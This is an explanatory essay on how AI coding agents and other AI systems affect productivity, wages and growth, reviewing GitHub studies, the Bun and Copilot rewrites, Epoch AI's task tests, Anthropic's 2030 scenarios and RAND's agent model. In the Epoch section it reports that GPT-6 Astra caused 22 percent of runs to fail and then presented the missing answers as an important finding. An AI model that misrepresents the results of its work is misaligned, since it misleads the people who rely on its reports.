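In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return a finished change. They compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with non-users at the same time would have been less reliable because many non-users may have been using AI privately.

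The table gives the combined effect of all three generations of tools on output, measured at six stages. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a "commit". They then propose changes to a project in a "pull request", which colleagues review, and eventually publish a new version, called a "release".

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
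| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone increased commits by about 40 percent. Agents working alongside developers brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents working alone brought it to 180 percent. Releases rose by only 30 percent, because each stage after the code is written still needs people to review, combine and decide.

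Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, half the value Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy. If code and review were equally important and the amount of review stayed fixed, unlimited code would raise finished output by 26 percent, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 would let it double. Developers can move time from writing to reviewing, which raises this limit, but the estimate suggests that the human stages limit output more than most growth models assume.

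More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined. Either the extra apps are poor, or people have not found them yet. The marketplaces don't include software that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where the gains could be larger.

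In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized firm that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The monthly average per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

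Part of that rise was a general trend at the company. To separate it from the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and measured the trend using developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI and grew with use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, and neither is clearly different from zero. Those methods probably understate a gain that builds up over time, but its exact size remains uncertain.

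The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features rose along with the number of changes. The estimated gain was 44 percent in newer projects and 12 percent in those begun before 2022, though the smaller figure could be due to chance. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending.

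Checking became the bottleneck, as Catalini and colleagues would predict. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by using AI reviewers. By the end, people reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewed 84 percent, up from 19 percent.

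The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic version of the checking argument, at least for software, because the company replaced much of its human review without a sudden drop in quality. But reversals capture only mistakes that somebody noticed soon afterwards. They would not capture code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years, and Catalini and colleagues worry most about hidden problems of that kind.

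### Two large rewrites

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used agents to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Sumner disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and that much of the work used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model.

According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and another corrected them. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms before the team adopted it. But users and developers later found 19 things that had stopped working, which the team says it has fixed.

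Sumner put the AI bill at about $165,000 and estimated that three developers would have needed a year to do the job by hand. At an assumed $200,000 a year per developer, that labour would have cost $600,000. AI therefore cut the calendar time by 97 percent, but it cut the cost, which is what growth formulas use, by only about 70 percent, before counting the time of the people who supervised and repaired the work.

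Finishing the Rust rewrite of Bun took longer than writing the code. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun still had no new stable release on July 27, more than ten weeks after the team had adopted the Rust code. Open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. People were already using the new code through Anthropic's coding agent by then, but the queue of pull requests is what one would expect when agents write code faster than people can review it.

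GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in a similar way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, with automatic tests, human review and regular releases throughout. The 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they covered all the code. Reviewers are unlikely to have read that much code closely, so the tests probably did most of the checking.

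Headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) discusses this claim under the heading "Hype vs. Reality". According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer had a team's support and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

GitHub's Stephen Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Its value is therefore easy to overstate. If GitHub would not have paid a team to spend a year on it, the rewrite was worth less to GitHub than a year of the team's time. The gain to the economy is the rewrite's value minus its cost, which may be much smaller than the cost of the labour that agents replaced.

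Rewriting an existing program also suits agents unusually well because, unlike most work, it starts with a finished version to copy. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and its tests can catch many mistakes while the agent works.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on work that is harder to specify. Its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and short research articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand over the task.

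In the October 2026 round, the best two models scored 65 percent on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not put AI 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and failed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models under test.

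One quick check at the end can miss that kind of mistake. The report would have looked complete, and a reader would have had to go back to the experiment's settings to find the error.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of AI ability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

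These are the tasks of one small research group, and Epoch had already removed chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as AI reaches that level on more tasks. On this view, a score can rise for years with little effect on output and then have a large effect, much like the reliability figures in the invented example.

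### If other sectors resemble software

Software is a small industry, so gains confined to it would add little to growth unless they also sped up AI research. The larger question is what would happen if agents also moved from single tasks to finished work in other fields.

This rough calculation assumes that within ten years firms use agents for 40 percent of the economy's tasks, and that labour is 53 percent of the cost of each task, as in Acemoglu's estimate. If the same developers produce 30 percent more releases, each release takes 23 percent less labour. Applying that saving to all the affected tasks raises TFP by about 4.9 percent over the decade, or just under half a percentage point a year. Using commits instead of releases gives a 64 percent saving and a gain of about 1.3 points a year. Both gains are one-time increases in the level of TFP, so they would not permanently raise its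 growth rate. If the lack of extra app use were typical, the benefit would be smaller still.

Other sectors could do worse than software because more of their tasks are hard in Acemoglu's sense. A program either passes or fails its tests, usually within minutes, and developers can reverse a bad change. In other sectors, experts often disagree about what good work looks like. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* mentions a set of professional tasks on which human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

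The same article reports on GDPx, a November 2026 test in which the research firm SemiAnalysis gave AI models long assignments in eleven fields. The best model completed 12 percent of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance assignment, models had to find the relevant facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. Physical work, such as repairing a boiler, is a further obstacle because software agents cannot do it.

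In some respects, software may instead understate the gains that agents could bring in other sectors. People have limited time for new apps, but many want more medical care or faster planning permission, so people would use extra output in those areas sooner. The 30 percent figure also comes from a period when firms had barely begun to reorganise around agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain from AI was still growing nine months after developers started using it.

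Agents are also getting better at producing finished work outside software. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8.

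## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030

The evidence from software covers only one industry. To draw conclusions about the whole economy, economists have to assume how many tasks AI will reach, how often firms will use it and how much it will save each time. Korinek and colleagues built a model of the US economy in which readers can change these assumptions and see the effects on growth, wages and unemployment at the start of 2030. They also developed three scenarios of their own, called modest, substantial and extreme change.

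The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic potential, and one of the model's inputs comes from data on its own customers. But the equations are public, and outside economists including Acemoglu commented on a draft. The company also published an interactive version online, *What will our economic future look like?*, with a list of reviewers' unresolved criticisms.

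### The five inputs

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five numbers:

- $m$ is the share of tasks that AI can affect, out of all the tasks people did before AI, weighted by wages.
- $d$ is how often people or firms use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts and firms use it for four contracts in ten, $d$ is 0.4.
- $a$ is the gain in productivity each time, in logarithms. A gain of 0.30 makes the work 1.35 times as productive and cuts its cost by 26 percent.
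- $\psi$, the automation share, is the part of AI's work that it does without a worker.
- $\rho$ is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect ($m$) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How often firms use it ($d$) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain per task ($a$) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
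| Automation share ($\psi$) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task ($\rho$) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of people's former work that involves AI ($m\times d$) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The automation share is the model's closest measure of the difference between narrow and agentic AI. Korinek and colleagues write that a share of 0.5 describes how people use chatbots today and 0.9 describes a world in which agentic use is the norm. The extreme scenario therefore has widespread agents but not general AI, since people still do 70 percent of their former work without AI, including everything physical.

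### From the inputs to productivity

Labour accounts for 60 percent of costs in the model, so by Hulten's theorem the gain in TFP is roughly $0.6\times m\times d\times a$. For the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios this gives

$$0.6\times0.2\times0.2\times0.30=0.007$$

$$0.6\times0.3\times0.4\times0.45=0.032$$

$$0.6\times0.5\times0.6\times0.80=0.144$$

The full model gives TFP gains of 0.7 percent in the modest case, 3.1 percent in the substantial case and 13.4 percent in the extreme case. The shortcut is almost exact in the modest case and slightly high in the substantial one. In the extreme case it gives 0.144, which is a logarithm and corresponds to a rise of 15.5 percent, so it is too high by 2.1 percentage points rather than 1.

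The shortcut overshoots because it applies the whole saving to the original spending share of the work that AI takes on or helps with, even though that share shrinks as the work gets cheaper. In the extreme scenario, this work starts at 18 percent of all costs (30 percent of labour's 60 percent) and then becomes 55 percent cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, firms buy more of it, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending falls to about 13 percent. US computer manufacturing's share shrank in the same way.

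The shortcut does not include the automation share, so a tool that lets a worker do a task at half the cost raises TFP as much as an agent that does the task alone at half the cost. In this model, agents raise TFP more than tools do only if they reach more tasks, spread faster or save more per task. All three happen in the extreme scenario, so its results cannot show how much of the growth comes from agents working alone.

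Automation affects GDP because firms have to buy or rent the machines that replace workers. If displaced workers could change jobs at once, GDP in the extreme scenario would be a little over 40 percent above the path without AI, according to the model's equations. Lowering the automation share alone to 0.5 would leave GDP about a third above that path, with no change in TFP.

The GitHub developers described above provide a check on whether the scenarios' gains per task are plausible. AI tools raised their releases by 30 percent, a log gain of 0.26, which is slightly below even the modest scenario's 0.30. Their commits rose 2.8-fold, a log gain of 1.03, well above the extreme scenario's 0.80. The plausible gain in other kinds of work therefore depends largely on whether they have as many stages after the AI's part as software does.

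### Growth in the three scenarios

The table shows the results at the start of 2030. GDP, capital and wages are relative to an economy without AI, which grows by 2 percent a year. The growth rates cover the previous twelve months.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
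| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages, cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages, all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds the equivalent of ten months of ordinary growth. The TFP gain is about the same as Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, but arrives in six years. Korinek and colleagues designed the scenarios to cover roughly the range of published forecasts, so the match isn't independent support for his figure.

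Growth of 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7 percent the US economy reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Anthropic's public page describes this scenario as growth at twice the normal rate. That matches the scenario's average of about 4 percent from mid-2026 onwards, but growth is faster than that by the last year.

The extreme scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent a year would double the economy every four and a half years. Less than half of the rise in GDP comes from TFP, and most of the rest comes from investment. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a capital stock 56 percent larger means extra buildings, machines and data centres worth almost two years of GDP, most of them built in 2028 and 2029. Without AI, the same economy would invest about a quarter of its GDP each year.

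This seems to me the least convincing part of the extreme scenario.

Korinek and colleagues argue that firms can build data centres in a year or two with money from around the world. But they don't model how much people save, and they acknowledge that capital responds more strongly in their model than past saving would suggest. If it responded a third as strongly, GDP would be 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the average wage would be 9 percent below the path without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

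The extreme scenario is also more a very large rise in the level of productivity than a lasting change in its growth rate. In the model, AI can affect at most the 62 percent of people's tasks that are cognitive. Even if AI did all of these for free, TFP would rise only about 2.6-fold, because the remaining tasks would hold back output. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but if we extend their curves for the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to TFP growth would be about 6 percentage points in 2029 and 7 in 2030, then fall to about 4 by 2033 as AI ran out of new tasks.

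### Wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The first is cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62 percent of employment. The second is all other occupations, such as building, driving and cleaning, whose tasks AI does not affect directly.

As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people to do them, while economic growth raises demand for other kinds of work. In Anthropic's example, faster design work and permits would let builders start more projects, which would raise demand for construction workers. Workers in these other occupations become scarce. In the extreme scenario, their wages rise by a third, while cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level.

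Unemployment rises because changing occupation takes time. From 2010 to 2019, only about one in seven unemployed people who found work moved from one of these groups to the other. To match that, Korinek and colleagues assume that searching for a job outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They lower the figure to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one because, they argue, many displaced workers would be looking at the same time for jobs that employers had not yet created. AI has not displaced enough people for anyone to estimate these figures.

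The split between lower wages and fewer jobs depends on how fast wages adjust, which is also poorly known. The main results assume that half of the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage at which everyone would find work closes each year. The next table shows the extreme scenario under other assumptions.

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage | Unemployment, cognitive workers | GDP |
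|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| A quarter of the gap each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

GDP varies fairly little, but cognitive unemployment ranges from below its normal level to almost 25 percent. The well-known 17.9 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the fall in demand for cognitive work that causes it.

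In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by about a third but labour's share of it falls by a quarter, so total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive almost the entire gain. According to Korinek and colleagues, restoring cognitive workers' income would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, similar to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and would still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

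The model divides workers into only two groups, which is very coarse. It counts registered nurses as cognitive workers, along with teachers and engineers, even though Anthropic's page names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into. Some reviewers also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Measured and assumed inputs

All the values for 2030 are assumptions. The values for 2026 have more behind them, though only $m$ comes close to being a measurement.

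The figure comes from *Labor market impacts*, in which Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) examined the work tasks people bring to Claude. They counted a task if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appeared often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. They gave full weight to tasks Claude did by itself and half weight to tasks it did with a person. Averaged by working time, the figure is 22 percent for cognitive occupations, 1 percent for the others and 14 percent overall. The true figure is probably higher, because Claude is only one of several AI systems and the data are from late 2025.

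Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values of $m$ on a different basis, from the range of the Eloundou ratings, which describe what AI could do in theory. Those ratings were already far above actual use when the scenarios began. In computing and mathematical jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory found that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. Some of the rise in $m$ therefore reflects a change in how it is measured. This matters less than it might, because $m$ and $d$ always appear multiplied together.

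The value of $d$ is a judgement based on surveys. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent because a firm that uses AI uses it for only some of its work. Other sources give very different numbers for firms. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp in which 56 percent of businesses paid for AI in August 2026.

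In 2026, $a$ already differs between the scenarios, ranging from 0.30 to 0.45. Those values reflect trials and reports from firms that use AI heavily. An earlier estimate from conversations with Claude was 1.6, which would mean people work five times as fast. Korinek and colleagues use values about a quarter as large.

The labour share of 60 percent is a conventional value. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Using 53 percent instead would reduce the TFP gains by about an eighth.

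### Why the paths separate only after 2027

With these starting values, AI plays a part in about 1.4 percent of people's former work in mid-2026. By 2030 that share has to triple in the modest scenario, rise almost ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues assume that $m$ and $d$ follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off. The table gives the share of people's former work that involves AI under these curves.

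| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

By the start of 2028, the TFP gains from the shortcut are 0.4, 0.9 and 2.7 percent in the three scenarios. More than four fifths of the final gap between the modest and extreme scenarios develops in the last two years, when each increase in $m$ is multiplied by a larger $d$ and a larger $a$.

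The weak effects so far are therefore compatible with all three scenarios. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. They found a 14 percent drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point in unemployment between the most and least exposed workers. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by only 1.6 points by 2030, so clear evidence might not appear until near the end of the decade.

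In the meantime, the scenarios' inputs may be more informative than GDP or unemployment. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, its use and the gains from it are growing. A recession or another shock could hide AI's effect on GDP, but researchers could still measure how often firms use AI and how much time it saves.

Adoption is probably the input most likely to fall short. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. If AI reached the extreme scenario's abilities and gains per task, but firms used it only as often as in the modest scenario, the TFP gain by 2030 would be about 4 percent rather than 13 percent. That is fairly close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

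### What the US public expects

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked them when AI will do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people will use AI at work, whether AI will work alone, how much time it saves and how long displaced workers will need to find a job in a new occupation.

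The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would be automation, and AI would cut the time for a suitable task by a third. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on each of the 3,259 complete sets of answers. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above that path.

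The survey did not ask the public to forecast GDP, so these figures are inferred from their other answers and depend heavily on how the survey measured AI's ability. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but their median estimate of the share of their own working time AI could cover was 27 percent. If 27 percent were right for all cognitive work, the median answers on use and time savings would imply a TFP gain of about 1.6 percent, compared with more than 4 percent using the list of tasks.

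### What the model leaves out

The scenarios do not include robots, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues do not go beyond 2030. If robots also improved quickly, physical work would hold back growth less, and the large wage gains in other occupations might disappear.

The model also doesn't account for a slump in demand. When people lose their jobs they usually spend less, which can put other people out of work. Nolan points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, whether or not anyone can afford to buy it. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where 12 percent of workers are unemployed and labour income has not grown in line with output. Government support or a boom in data centre construction could raise demand, but the model leaves those out too.

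Nearly all of the growth comes from doing existing kinds of work more cheaply, and faster research contributes almost nothing. AI raises research spending only by making the whole economy larger, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound because AI's discoveries do not speed up automation in their model, unlike in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

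Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek and colleagues include the results of self-improvement in the gains they assume for each task, but they don't model how it would happen. The 15 percent growth is therefore not evidence that self-improving AI would produce growth that fast.

Reviewers disagreed about which way the scenarios err. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

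According to Nolan, the economist Ben Moll, who also commented on the draft, rejects predictions of double-digit growth within ten years, as does Alex Imas. Moll argues that such growth would require AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies and to start improving itself. People would also have to keep spending on the things AI makes cheap, total demand would have to keep up with output, and the economy would have to avoid major cyber incidents that damaged trust and investment. He suspects that people in the AI industry generalise from their own field to the whole economy.

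Moll has bet on this view. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those stakes, the other side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, Moll would lose the bet four years before the deadline.

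## RAND's comparison of AI tools with autonomous agents to 2045

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people still do 70 percent of their former work without AI. Sytsma, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, modelled a future in which no work needs people. The model, published in October 2025, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and firms can add as many agents as their computing hardware can run.

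Agent World represents AGI, which is far more capable than the agents now on sale. Even the weakest agent in the model is as productive as an average worker, and agents can do every job, from accounting to plumbing. Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundary cases rather than predictions.

### The two production functions

In Tool World, output is

$$Y=K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is GDP, $K$ is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, $A$ is the level of technology and $L_H$ is the number of human workers. The exponent $\alpha$ is capital's share of national income, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. Doubling the capital stock therefore raises output by only 27 percent, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. In the long run, such an economy grows only as fast as its workforce and its technology allow. Both depend on the human population, whose growth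 slows from 0.7 to 0.5 percent a year by 2045.

In Agent World, output is

$$Y=K^{\alpha}\,\big[A\,(L_H+\omega L_{AI})\big]^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L_{AI}$ is the number of agents and $\omega$ is the number of average workers that one agent can replace. The plus sign makes agents and people perfect substitutes. If $\omega$ is 2, an extra agent always adds as much output as two extra workers would.

Firms get agents by buying hardware:

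$$L_{AI}=\chi K_C$$

Here $K_C$ is the stock of computing hardware and $\chi$ is the number of agents that one unit of it can run. The economy spends a fixed share of GDP on hardware. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys 26 times as much of it in 2045 as in 2025.

This means growth no longer depends on population. Once agents do nearly all the work, doubling both ordinary capital and hardware doubles output without more people, and the extra output pays for more of both. If agents make up only nine tenths of the effective workforce, doubling capital and hardware still raises output by 93 percent.

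From a take-off year onwards, agents also get better at copying themselves. Sytsma represents this by letting $\chi$ rise as the hardware price $P$ falls:

$$\chi(t)=\chi_0\left(\frac{P(2025)}{P(t)}\right)^{\eta}$$

When $\eta$ is 0.1, its lowest value, a unit of hardware runs 38 percent more agents in 2045 than in 2025. When $\eta$ is 1, it runs 26 times as many, in addition to the 26-fold gain from cheaper hardware.

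Agents do research as well. Technology improves each year by

$$\dot A=\lambda R A^{\phi}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets TFP growth at 0.9 percent in 2025. Sytsma sets $\phi$ at 0.45, and any value below one makes growth semi-endogenous. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent. In Agent World, each AI researcher counts as at least one human researcher.

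Tool World understates what AI tools can do because, in this scenario, they help only researchers. If AI lets a customer service worker handle 14 percent more chats, Tool World's output does not rise. Its growth is 0.2 percentage points a year above the path without AI, which Sytsma notes is close to Acemoglu's estimate. But Acemoglu counted savings in ordinary work and left out faster research, so the two results measure different effects and do not confirm each other. Adding the OECD's higher estimates for ordinary work, up to 1.3 percentage points a year of labour productivity growth, would noticeably narrow the gap between the two worlds.

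### A thousand runs of the model

Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so Sytsma used the Monte Carlo method, running the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Each run takes one value from the range for each uncertain input and calculates growth in both worlds. The sampling technique spreads the values evenly over each range. The table includes Sytsma's own grading of the evidence.

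| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP saved and invested | 20–30% | Well established |
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Limited |
| Extra research output from AI tools | 10–90% | Limited |
| Workers one agent can replace ($\omega$) | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers one agent can replace | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of hardware ($\chi$) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
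| Earliest take-off year | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of $\chi$ to cheaper hardware ($\eta$) | 0.1–1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in $\phi$ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Sytsma bases the upper limit for $\omega$ on an agent that works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person, and might also be roughly twice as productive. The lower limit for hardware investment is close to global spending on cloud computing in late 2024, a level that AI investment has since exceeded. The upper limit represents something like a wartime effort.

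Hardware is measured in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work a processor does in a day at $10^{15}$ calculations a second, which is about the speed of the human brain by one common estimate. At that speed, a full-time working year comes to about 87 petaFLOP-days. To do the same work, an agent needs 100 petaFLOP-days at the top of the range for $\chi$ and 100,000 at the bottom.

### Results

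| | Without AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean GDP growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median GDP growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (without AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Its GDP in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times as large, but a few extreme runs pull up that average. Twenty years of growth at the median rates would make Agent World only 1.65 times as large. A single run in which Agent World ended up 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average ratio, and Sytsma reports differences of several orders of magnitude in the most extreme runs.

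Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents being inefficient and short of hardware in those runs. Another reason, judging by the equations, is that the formula for Agent World omits the help that human researchers get from AI in Tool World, so a world with few agents can do less research. A real economy with weak agents would presumably keep its tools, so these runs look like an artifact of the model's set-up.

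Sytsma also grouped the runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents. Where that share is below 25 percent, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where it is above 90 percent, the gap in annual growth exceeds 30 percentage points by 2045. Sytsma interprets this as a threshold, because research gets harder as knowledge accumulates and only a very large number of AI researchers can make up for it. Partial adoption might then bring only a small part of the benefit.

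Much of the jump may come from measuring agents as a share of researchers. With one agent per human researcher, the share is 50 percent. With nine it is 90 percent, and with 999 it is 99.9 percent. The top group can include economies with a hundred times as many AI researchers as others in it. Economies with that many AI researchers probably also have huge numbers of agents in production, which would raise growth even if the researchers discovered nothing. So the grouping does not show that a country would gain 30 points by raising the share of agents in its laboratories from 50 to 90 percent.

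Several of the published figures differ between the summary, the main text and the appendix:

| Quantity | Figures given |
|---|---|
| Agent World's GDP relative to Tool World's in 2045 | about 3 times, 3.6 times, nearly 4 times |
| Growth gap in 2045 with over 90% AI researchers | over 15 points, 25 or more, over 30 |
| Researchers one agent can replace | 1–10, 1–20 |
| Yearly depreciation of computing hardware | 10%, 15% |

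The difference in the first row is mostly loose rounding, but the second row shows a twofold difference in one of the main findings. Sytsma also describes a higher $\phi$ as making ideas harder to find, but in the printed technology equation it makes them easier to find. Since the range for changes in $\phi$ is symmetric around zero, reversing the sign would leave the overall spread of results about the same.

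### What the spread of results means

The spread of results from a Monte Carlo simulation can describe real frequencies if the inputs come from data. For example, to estimate exposure to a pollutant in drinking water, researchers can measure how much water people drink and draw values from those measurements. In *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*, the US Environmental Protection Agency accepts the method for risk assessment "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions".

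No economy with AGI exists to supply such data, so Sytsma chose the ranges for agents by judgement. The 2 percent of runs in which Tool World wins is therefore the share of sampled combinations that gave that result, not the probability of it happening. More runs would make the average more precise but would add no evidence about AI.

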